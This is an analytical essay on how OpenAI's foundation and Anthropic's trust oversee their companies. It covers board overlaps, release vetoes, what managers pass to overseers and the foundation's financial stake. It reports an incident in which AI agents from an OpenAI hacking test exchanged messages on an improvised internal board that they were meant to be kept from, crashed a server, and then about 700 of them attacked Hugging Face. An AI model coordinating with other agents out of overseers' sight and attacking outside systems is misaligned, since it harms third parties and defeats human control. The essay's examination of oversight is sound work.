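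Under Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations, owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when she balances profit against the public benefit, unless it would also give her one at an ordinary company. Anthropic and OpenAI have controlling bodies largely because of the tension between share price and mission, but the law mostly does not treat that tension as a conflict of interest.

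Courts have been stricter about people who serve on two boards. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), a company called Signal owned 50.5% of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two men who sat on both boards used UOP's information to calculate that Signal could profitably pay up to $24 a share. Signal paid $21, and UOP's other directors never saw the study. The Delaware Supreme Court found the deal unfair to UOP's minority shareholders and held that a person who sits on two boards owes undiluted loyalty to each company.

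The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group have the same mission, so their directors face conflicts of loyalty less often than Signal's directors did. Conflicts still arise when the company's investors would gain from something that harms the mission, or when the foundation has to decide whether the company's directors have done their job.

### OpenAI's overlapping directors

When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the foundation had nine directors. Eight also sat on the company's board: Bret Taylor (the chair), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Larry Summers. The exception was Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the foundation's safety committee, the SSC.

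Summers left in November 2025. David Vélez, who runs the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page that critics of the company published in October 2026.

The California memorandum, signed on October 27, 2025, gave the foundation a year to add a director who did not sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026. Christiano used to work at OpenAI and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, serving until 2024.

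His appointment brought the foundation's board to eleven, two of whom did not sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It also said the timing made the appointment look more like a "PR move", because it came soon after OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the foundation had to appoint someone by late October anyway, so the timing is poor evidence of its motive. The number of directors on both boards supports the critics better, since it rose from eight to nine over the year.

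Kolter and Christiano attend the company's board meetings only as observers, so neither will be reviewing his own vote if the foundation later judges whether that board acted well. Observers also generally owe no fiduciary duty to the company, so both men owe loyalty only to the foundation.

Recusal can't do much on a board like this. Suppose the company's directors have voted unanimously to release the model with the worrying test result, and the foundation's board meets to consider replacing them. Nine of the foundation board's eleven members are those same directors. If they stay, they will be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. If all nine leave, only Kolter and Christiano remain, too few for an ordinary vote at most boards.

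The foundation could hand the question to a committee of Kolter and Christiano, who would both have to agree. Delaware requires at least two members for a committee that approves conflicted deals, and before September 2026 Kolter would have been the only one. The nine directors with both roles would still decide whether to set up the committee, what it could do and whether to keep it. They cannot be excluded from the process entirely, because they are a majority of the board that holds these powers.

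### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called giving five people so much power "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

The first five trustees, who took office in 2023, were Christiano, Neil Buddy Shah, Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson. Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, left within months over a potential conflict of interest, or the appearance of one. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the trust, Anthropic announced that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms. Shah, the chair, is the only remaining trustee whom the founders helped to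 choose.

The trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote. Citing the final prospectus, Zinner reports that they must first notify the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board, and that trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. When Anthropic announced a new trustee in July 2026, it said the existing trustees had made the choice "in consultation with the company".

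A group that picks its own members is hard for outsiders to take over. Investors can't fill the trust with people who want faster growth, and the founders can't simply appoint a friend. But the trustees may keep choosing people who think as they do, and outsiders have no easy way to correct that.

One-year terms let Anthropic's trust drop a member who misses meetings or has taken on a conflicting job. But a trustee who quarrels with the others may need their votes within months, which leaves trustees more exposed to one another than Federal Reserve governors are to a president. Ben Bernanke, who joined the trust in July 2026, used to chair the Fed, whose governors have fourteen-year terms so that politicians can't quickly punish an unpopular decision.

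The rules on money are stricter. Trustees must be financially disinterested, and Anthropic pays them only for their time and service. A trustee who votes for a costly delay loses nothing if the share price falls. A flat fee could still make trustees reluctant to annoy the company if they relied on it for much of their income, but that seems less of a concern for people who hold other positions like Bernanke's or Shah's.

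The stock ban doesn't stop trustees from later taking jobs at Anthropic. Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, and the ban on holding shares ends when the trustee leaves. Requiring former trustees to wait a year or two before taking a job there would weaken that incentive, though it would also deter some good candidates.

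After Cuéllar left, the trust had three members for about two months. If trustees elect directors by majority vote, as they elect each other, two people could have chosen a majority of the board of a company worth about a trillion dollars. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, became the fourth member on October 21. He joined Bernanke; Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; and Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank. The fifth seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

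Outsiders had little chance to check the trust's rules until shortly before the listing. On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and its provisions as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic published the trust agreement as an exhibit to its filing, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

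### Who sits on Anthropic's board

The trustees are financially disinterested, but they do not sit on the board that votes on whether to delay a model. According to loops, the directors they had elected as of October 2026 were Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Loops inferred by elimination that the trustees had elected Liddell. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and voting preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital, which invested in Anthropic.

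According to KSL, Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Both joined the board through the trust, and neither is an Anthropic executive. But Narasimhan runs Novartis, so he would have an ordinary conflict of interest if Novartis negotiated a large contract with Anthropic. He could recuse himself from that decision without leaving the board short of disinterested directors.

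Anthropic's exemption as a "controlled company" allows Daniela Amodei to sit on the nominating and governance committee, which creates a conflict that is harder to handle. The committee helps to choose people who will supervise her and her brother. It also hears in advance whom the trustees plan to appoint to the trust, so she can object to her future overseers before they start.

Advance notice does not give the committee a veto over new trustees. But because the trustees depend on Anthropic's managers for much of what they know about the company, they may not want to ignore an objection from its president. She could recuse herself from the committee's discussions of new trustees and still take part in its other work.

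Dario Amodei also votes the Anthropic shares owned by two charities, which have given him irrevocable proxies, Rijo reports. The charities therefore cannot use those votes against him in the election of directors, though an outsider looking at a list of shareholders might assume that they vote independently.

### Directors with other businesses

People with enough experience to direct a large AI company often have businesses of their own. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in March 2023. He said he wanted to avoid conflicts between OpenAI and the AI companies that his venture capital firm, Greylock, was backing. He had also co-founded Inflection AI, which was building its own chatbot.

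Hoffman's resignation dealt with his conflict but also helped change the balance of the board. Two other directors, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, also left that year, and the board shrank from nine people to six. In November, four of the six dismissed Altman, which would have taken five votes on a board of nine.

Jay Kreps's departure from Anthropic's board likewise changed the balance there, by ending the trust's working majority. Ewan Kingston, a philosopher who teaches business ethics, dates the departure to May 22, 2026. Whether Kreps had a conflict is less clear than in Hoffman's case, since loops only presumes it.

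Altman has kept both his job and his outside investments. He holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which draws on documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. About $1.7 billion of that is in Helion, a fusion energy company that has been in talks to sell power to OpenAI. Around two months after the California memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip maker in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all own shares. Taylor, the chair, runs Sierra, which belongs to an OpenAI partner programme.

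A ban on owning OpenAI shares would not affect any of these holdings. Altman could profit from the Cerebras contract even if OpenAI overpaid. But OpenAI may have needed the chips and gotten a good price, and a stake in a supplier does not show that anyone chose it for the wrong reason.

Recusal is much more useful for the Cerebras contract than for the overlap between the boards. The company had seven directors at the time, so if Altman and D'Angelo had stepped aside, the other five could still have held a proper vote under Delaware's rules. But Altman is also chief executive, and the people who negotiate with suppliers work for him, so the five would have needed their own advice on the price and on whether another chip maker could do the job.

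The public learned much of this from a lawsuit. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well OpenAI is governed because the law requires companies like it to publish little. Anthropic is now listed, so it must report its larger deals with directors and executives to the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI would have to do the same if it sold shares to the public.

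### Independence and knowledge

*OpenAI Report Card* argues that it was never realistic to expect two nearly identical boards to put the mission ahead of profit. In May 2026 the same critics wrote to California's attorney general that the structure "does not have sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight." Even sincere directors find it hard to overrule themselves, so the argument does not depend on anyone being dishonest.

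Few of Anthropic's trustees specialise in AI safety, although Anthropic describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Christiano and Matheny, the two safety experts among the first trustees, had both left by 2024. Mowshowitz called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." Kingston thought in 2026 that it represented foreign policy and economic disruption fairly well, but had less to offer on how to keep control of advanced AI. He did note that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of losing that control.

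Addressing one of these two complaints can make the other worse. The people who understand advanced AI best have often worked for an AI company, invested in one or advised one. Christiano has been an OpenAI employee and an Anthropic trustee, and both the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust wanted him anyway. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties would also exclude most of the people who could tell whether a worrying test result is a fluke.

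An independent board can also harm the company. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a separate board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in Unilever. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it damaged Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed." He called the arrangement ill-considered.

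Fried's objection is strongest when the parent company's shareholders want only a return on their money. Investors in a company with a public mission have agreed to different terms, and if they could easily remove the directors, the directors would not protect the mission for long. But Fried is right that people who have nothing to lose from a decision may not think hard enough about it. Anthropic's trustees, for example, would lose nothing if they forced a pointless three-month delay.

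Directors who sit on both the foundation's and the company's boards learn of problems sooner than foundation directors who depend on reports. They also have more ways to act. If OpenAI's overlapping directors decided that a model's release should be delayed, they could vote for the delay right away on the company's board, without first having to replace any of its members.

OpenAI's 2023 crisis partly supports each side. Most of the directors who dismissed Altman did not work at OpenAI, and they were willing to act against a popular chief executive. According to Fortune, nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him. An independent review later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. Directors with closer ties to the company might have won over the staff more easily, but they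 would also have been less likely to dismiss him.

Most of the foundation's directors could be people without seats on the company's board, while the rest still knew the business from inside. If four of the nine directors who sit on both boards gave up their company seats, six of the foundation's eleven directors would sit only on its board. Those six could outvote the five who remained on both boards on whether to replace the company's directors. They could also attend the company's board meetings as observers, as Kolter and Christiano already do.

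## What the controlling body can see and stop

Replacing directors is slow, so a controlling body that wants to stop a particular release has to learn of it in time and have some power over the release itself. The OpenAI Foundation has that power through its safety committee, the SSC, which reviews models before they are released. Anthropic's trust has a direct veto only in special cases, and may learn of managers' decisions after they are made.

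### Release decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI's own staff test its models. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, described the safety teams in May 2026 when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. About 200 people worked on safety, according to coverage from The Verge reposted by techyes (2026). A safety systems team ran evaluations and built guardrails, and a preparedness team handled the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team shortly before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

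Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capability and whether the safeguards are good enough. Stokel-Walker reported that the group can only make recommendations and that the chief executive decides.

The SSC can overrule Altman. OpenAI agreed in the California memorandum that the committee can require safety changes, including halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. If the model with the worrying cyberattack result fell just below OpenAI's threshold for dangerous hacking ability, the advisory group could recommend release and Altman could agree, but the SSC could still insist on the three months. The foundation and the company also promised to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions that concern safety and security. Robert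 Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

The scope of the approval right is unclear. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of OpenAI's critics, complained in September that OpenAI had not published the contract's wording or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. A launch surely counts, but a decision to keep training a model, or to test it behind a weak barrier to the internet, might not. The strongest measure in the memorandum is halting a release, which would not prevent damage a model does before then.

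The Preparedness Framework also doesn't reflect the company's current structure. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025, so it didn't mention the SSC's power to require safeguards or the split between the foundation and the company. A manager who followed it would escalate no higher than the chief executive. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised an update.

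In May, OpenAI had published a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53, California's AI safety law, if it violates that framework. But only the older, broader document sets out the duties of the Safety Advisory Group, so the group's review depends largely on OpenAI keeping its promise.

The foundation's board can overrule the SSC. The board set out the committee's authority in a written resolution in September 2024. It can change that authority but must give California's attorney general advance notice of material changes. Nine of the board's eleven members are also directors of the company. If the SSC delayed an important model, these members, who are also responsible for the company's revenue, could vote to narrow the committee's powers, although having to notify the attorney general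 first is some deterrent.

### The SSC's record

Kolter testified that the SSC had formally requested a delay twice. He said the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed the model many other times, and that nobody had pushed back. No outright halt is on the public record.

The informal delays suggest that if managers need the committee's approval to launch, it can slow them down just by asking a question, because they can't finish the review without answering. But Not For Private Gain noted that little else is known about when and why the committee used its powers. If there were only two delays of three days each, they would have barely affected OpenAI, and the lack of pushback would be poor evidence of how the company would react to a delay of three months. Some of the delays may also predate the memorandum, since the SSC does.

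The secrecy matters most when someone disputes a release. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing", according to Fortune, because the law requires little more than that companies choose a safety plan, follow it and be honest about it. If the SSC reviewed that release, knowing its reasons would help outsiders judge the accusation and help the foundation's other directors judge the SSC.

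### Release decisions at Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus bars the trust from managing the company or setting its strategy, but is less clear about who has the final say on a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, took effect on July 8 and sets out how the company assesses those risks. Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists write a Risk Report on the models in public use and some that only staff can use. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead. The officer's duties include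 approving releases, which implies that either the officer or the chief executive can refuse to approve one.

The policy gives the trustees a part on these occasions:

| Occasion | The trustees' part | Can they refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary Risk Report | They receive the decision, the report and the staff's feedback promptly after approval | No |
| A Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals' models | They vote on the report, as does the board | Yes |
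| An outside review of a Risk Report | They can request one and must approve the reviewers | They can reject reviewers |
| A change to the policy | The board consults them before it approves the change | No |
| The time between reports | They receive regular briefings on training, tests, safeguards and risks | No |

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release, and the policy sets no deadline for telling the trustees about a particular launch. The trustees may learn of a new model before its release, if a briefing falls before then, or only after customers have it.

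The worrying test result might not appear in a Risk Report. Each report must cover at least four dangers: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and AI that automates research. Cyberattacks are not listed separately, though Anthropic can add other dangers. The trustees would more likely hear of the result in a briefing, and they could not order a delay themselves.

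The board can overrule the managers, and its two-member safety and risk committee has more time than the full board to review test results. But the full board receives notices and decides on approvals under the policy, so the committee members would need two more votes to stop a release.

The trustees' one direct veto concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the danger its models add to that already posed by other companies' models. In the cyberattack case, managers might argue that a rival already sells a model with the same ability, so a three-month delay would protect nobody. If this kind of argument plays "a major role" in the decision, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report.

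A veto makes sense here, because companies under competitive pressure will be most tempted by this argument. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer are the first to judge whether the argument played a major role. If they wanted to avoid a vote, they could rest their case on the safeguards instead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February version by the research organisation GovAI, described a lower threshold, with approval required whenever the decision rested partly on marginal risk.

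The trust can block releases directly in the marginal-risk cases, but otherwise only indirectly, through the trustees' power to replace directors. With that qualification, Bilanz's October 2026 description of the trust as able to block important decisions is true of releases.

Outside reviews can give the trustees an opinion that managers did not write. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people who do the review, nor their superiors, may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of the trustees, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. It does not promise to hold back a model in the meantime, so customers could be using a model for weeks before the trustees read the reviewers' doubts about it.

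### The trustees' record

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it had publicly judged too risky for general release, according to *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026). *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), says the company cited a leap in hacking ability and gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The trustees reportedly encouraged the limited release.

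No other known case is closer to the worrying test, and Anthropic chose caution. But if the managers already favoured a limited release, we can learn little from the trustees' encouragement about what would have happened if the two groups had disagreed. The decision may also have cost less than an ordinary delay. Nolan thought withholding the model could pay off in the long run for a company preparing to sell shares, and Anthropic could still work with the organisations that had access.

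The trustees' other known involvement was in the rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It now separates the measures it plans to take by itself from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

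Trustees who wanted a delay could once have pointed to a firm promise from Anthropic. They now have to argue about whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and managers know more about both. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but this gives the trustees no commitment to hold it to.

The board decides whether to change the policy, and the trust's formal role is to be consulted. When the policy was rewritten, the trust had not yet filled its fourth board seat, so its directors did not have a majority. The trustees may have supported the change, or they may have objected but been unable to prevent it.

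Two months later, version 3.2, effective April 29, gave the trustees the power to request outside reviews and approve reviewers, and made their regular briefings a formal requirement, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). The trustees may have asked for these powers, or managers may have offered them. There is no public record of the trustees rejecting a Risk Report, requesting an outside review or removing a director because of a model.

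### Who can use the models

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. A controlling body could replace every director of a company and still have no power over a copy that somebody else has the right to use.

Anthropic's trust owns a single share and no technology. It is entitled to advance notice of certain major steps, and Anthropic has a notice rule for transferring capable models. If it comes early enough, notice gives the trustees a chance to persuade the directors, or start replacing them, before the weights leave the company, but it does not let them veto the transfer.

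The OpenAI Foundation has stronger rights. In the California memorandum, OpenAI agreed to give the foundation, free of charge, whatever research, models, tools and staff it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what the foundation needs, its board decides. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also lists access to models and employees among the commitments.

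The company also needs the foundation's written approval for any sale of material assets or "Deemed Liquidation Event". In investors' contracts, that term often covers an exclusive licence of nearly everything a company owns. The memorandum does not list ordinary licences among the deals that need approval.

Microsoft has the most important licence. It once covered only technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI's nonprofit board decided when the company had reached AGI. By declaring AGI, the board could have denied Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, access to the most powerful models without electing or removing any directors.

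The power to declare AGI shrank in October 2025, when OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration and extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models built after AGI. In February 2026 they stated that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged.

Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause. OpenAI announced on April 27, 2026 that Microsoft's licence to its models and products still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The programmer Simon Willison, who compared the February and April statements, took that phrase to mean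 that the clause no longer applied (Willison, 2026), and The Decoder reported its removal as fact.

The old clause was an awkward safeguard because billions of dollars depended on a term that experts define differently, and an early declaration would have benefited OpenAI's investors at Microsoft's expense. Ending the clause removed that conflict, but the foundation can no longer withdraw the technology from Microsoft by its own decision, and the SSC's powers don't obviously replace that ability. If the SSC halted a finished model, OpenAI would have to keep it from its customers, but Microsoft might still be able to use it, depending on the detailed terms of the licence.

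### What managers pass on

People can use a power to stop a release only if they know there is a reason to. Members of OpenAI's board complained in 2023 that Altman had not been candid with them, and the memorandum is meant to prevent a repeat. Kolter can observe the company's board meetings and attend its committee meetings. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they are given about safety and security.

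These rights protect Kolter against directors who would rather keep him out. They protect him less against managers who don't tell the board about a problem, because he is automatically entitled only to information that managers have already given the board.

The Hugging Face attack began with problems of this kind. Not For Private Gain pieced together the sequence of events from OpenAI's disclosures. From May 12, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged messages on an improvised internal message board. Staff noticed the messages that month but did not understand their significance.

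On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test of its models' hacking abilities and advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on July 7. About 700 agents later took part in an attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face made the attack public.

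OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs in May, June or early July. Nobody was about to release these models, so no release review would have brought the problem to the committee. A report to the board might also have been reassuring if the staff closest to the tests thought that stopping them was unnecessary, since a controlling body that depends on managers also depends on what those managers have understood.

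The SSC would benefit from more staff of its own. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had anyone dedicated to helping them oversee the company. Kolter described 200 safety staff, but they work for the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

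The foundation could change this without the company's agreement. Its board has the final say on what staff and resources it reasonably needs, so it could ask for ten engineers to work for the SSC, with access to the test logs. Engineers borrowed from the company might hesitate to embarrass the managers they will return to, so it would be better to hire some from outside.

Anthropic's trustees depend on managers too, but they receive the staff's feedback on each Risk Report as well as the report itself. If a safety researcher writes that a conclusion is too optimistic, the trustees should be able to read the objection. Anthropic also promises to give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, which makes it riskier to leave out a bad result because many people could notice.

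Staff who think Anthropic has broken its policy can report it anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. The board hears of such reports every quarter, and promptly if a substantiated one involves a material safety risk. The policy does not require anyone to tell the trustees. They would depend on a director to tell them, though the directors they elect have good reason to do so. Sending the trustees a copy of the quarterly update would fix this with little effort.

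### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

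The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public can't yet tell which account is closer to the truth. An AI company has secrets that its staff must protect, including weaknesses in its safeguards that criminals could exploit. A researcher can also break a reasonable rule with good intentions. But a company could punish people for unwelcome warnings by enforcing confidentiality rules strictly against them.

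The effect on warnings depends only partly on who is right. Other researchers at OpenAI saw three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute that involved an outside evaluator. Unless they know exactly where the line was, their safest course is to tell METR less and put fewer doubts in writing. METR's evaluators do not work for OpenAI's managers, so they can notice problems that the managers have missed or played down. If researchers become guarded with METR, the SSC loses a check on what the company reports. It may not notice the loss, because it could receive no warning either when a model is safe or when researchers have withheld their concerns.

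A clear written rule on what staff may tell outside evaluators would help, as would a way for researchers to contact the SSC without going through their managers. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches of its policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. Those promises do not clearly cover a researcher accused of telling an outside evaluator too much.

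The SSC can check both sides' accounts of what happened at OpenAI. The foundation has a right of access to the company's employees, and the committee could use it to interview the remaining safety researchers without their managers present. It could ask them whether they have held anything back since October 9, and what they would have told METR a month earlier.

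## The foundation's financial stake in the company it controls

The OpenAI Foundation's assets consist almost entirely of OpenAI stock, so its directors have a reason to avoid a costly delay. OpenAI's nonprofit has had a financial stake in the company since 2019, but until October 2025 that stake was worth little unless OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable.

### The profit cap

When OpenAI set up its for-profit business in 2019, it capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which could return at most $1 billion. If that investment's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the nonprofit would get $2 billion, but if it came to $600 million, the investor would keep everything.

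OpenAI negotiated the caps separately with each investor. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps and that Microsoft was not part of the 100-fold round. According to the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, news outlets reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI has not confirmed. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would pass 600-fold after ten years. An investment that started below its cap and grew by less than 20% a year would never reach the cap, so the nonprofit would never receive excess returns from it.

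In 2019, OpenAI announced that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the business, and that only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts to investors and employees. These rules covered the directors' own financial interests, but not the nonprofit's claim on the excess profits.

### What the foundation gave up and received

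On October 28, 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares, whose value rises and falls in proportion to the company's. The foundation received a 26% stake worth roughly $130 billion, based on a company value of about $500 billion. Before that, it had the right to all profits above the caps. It also held about 2% of the equity, according to a 2023 report cited in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

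Whether the foundation gained from the exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes and on the old caps, which OpenAI has not published. The table assumes that investors and employees could have received up to $980 billion in total under the caps, and that the nonprofit would have received 2% until they reached that limit. It leaves out the foundation's right to receive more shares later.

| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit under the caps | Foundation with 26% | Others under the caps | Others with 74% |
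|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion | $490 billion | $370 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion | $980 billion | $740 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $520 billion | $980 billion | $1.48 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $980 billion | $3.7 trillion |

In this example, the foundation is better off with ordinary shares until OpenAI is worth about $1.32 trillion. Above that value, investors and employees are better off with them. If the caps add up to some other amount *C*, the crossing point is the company value *V* at which *V* − *C* = 0.26*V*, or about 1.35 times *C*. Real investors would have reached their caps at different times, which would make the crossing point less exact.

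The foundation therefore gave up most of its claim on the extreme outcome for which OpenAI had designed the cap. Even a small chance of that outcome affects which arrangement is worth more to the foundation. If OpenAI had a 96% chance of ending up worth $500 billion and a 4% chance of $5 trillion, the foundation's stake would be worth about the same either way, $170 billion under the caps and $177 billion with ordinary shares. At a 10% chance of $5 trillion, it would be worth $411 billion under the caps and $247 billion with ordinary shares. Transformer reported that Mowshowitz made a similar argument before the restructuring. He argued that at a fair price the nonprofit would keep more than half of the company, because it was selling a claim on the trillions that OpenAI might earn if AGI went well.

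The foundation did get money it can use much sooner. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that it now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the caps, the nonprofit might have waited decades for investors to collect their full returns, and it would have gotten almost nothing if OpenAI had done only fairly well. Not For Private Gain said it couldn't fully judge the exchange without knowing the old caps and the terms of the foundation's right to further shares.

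### The warrant and the $167 billion

That right is a warrant, a contract that will give the foundation additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in 2040. That requires average growth of about 16.6% a year. The foundation receives more shares the further the price ends above the target, but OpenAI describes the amount only as "significant additional equity".

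The warrant accounts for most of the difference between the $130 billion that OpenAI announced in October 2025 and the $167 billion that The New York Times reported on December 1, 2026. The newspaper's figure comes from the foundation's tax filing, which gives values for December 31, 2025. According to the report, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the 26% covers only the $140.2 billion in equity, not the $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same filing, calls these rights warrants. About $10 billion of the $37 billion increase therefore came from the equity, and the rest came from counting the warrant. If the foundation still owned exactly 26% at the end of 2025, the filing implies that OpenAI was worth about $539 billion.

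The $167 billion figure was eleven months old when the Times published it, and the newspaper thought the stake had almost certainly grown since. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) still gave the foundation's share as 26% in July 2026, and mentioned a possible valuation of $1 trillion if OpenAI went public. At that valuation, 26% would be worth $260 billion, though the percentage would fall if OpenAI sold new shares.

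Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant could make the foundation favour speed when the public needed caution, and that this could bias the SSC. A warrant does reward risk more than ordinary shares do. One strategy might be certain to multiply the share price by eight by 2040, while another had an even chance of multiplying it by sixteen or reducing it to zero. An ordinary share would be worth the same on average under both, but the warrant could pay out only under the second. The effect on any single release is probably small, because OpenAI would have almost fourteen years to catch up after a three-month delay in 2026. It would matter more if the directors thought the delay would make OpenAI lose its lead permanently.

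### A $13 billion delay

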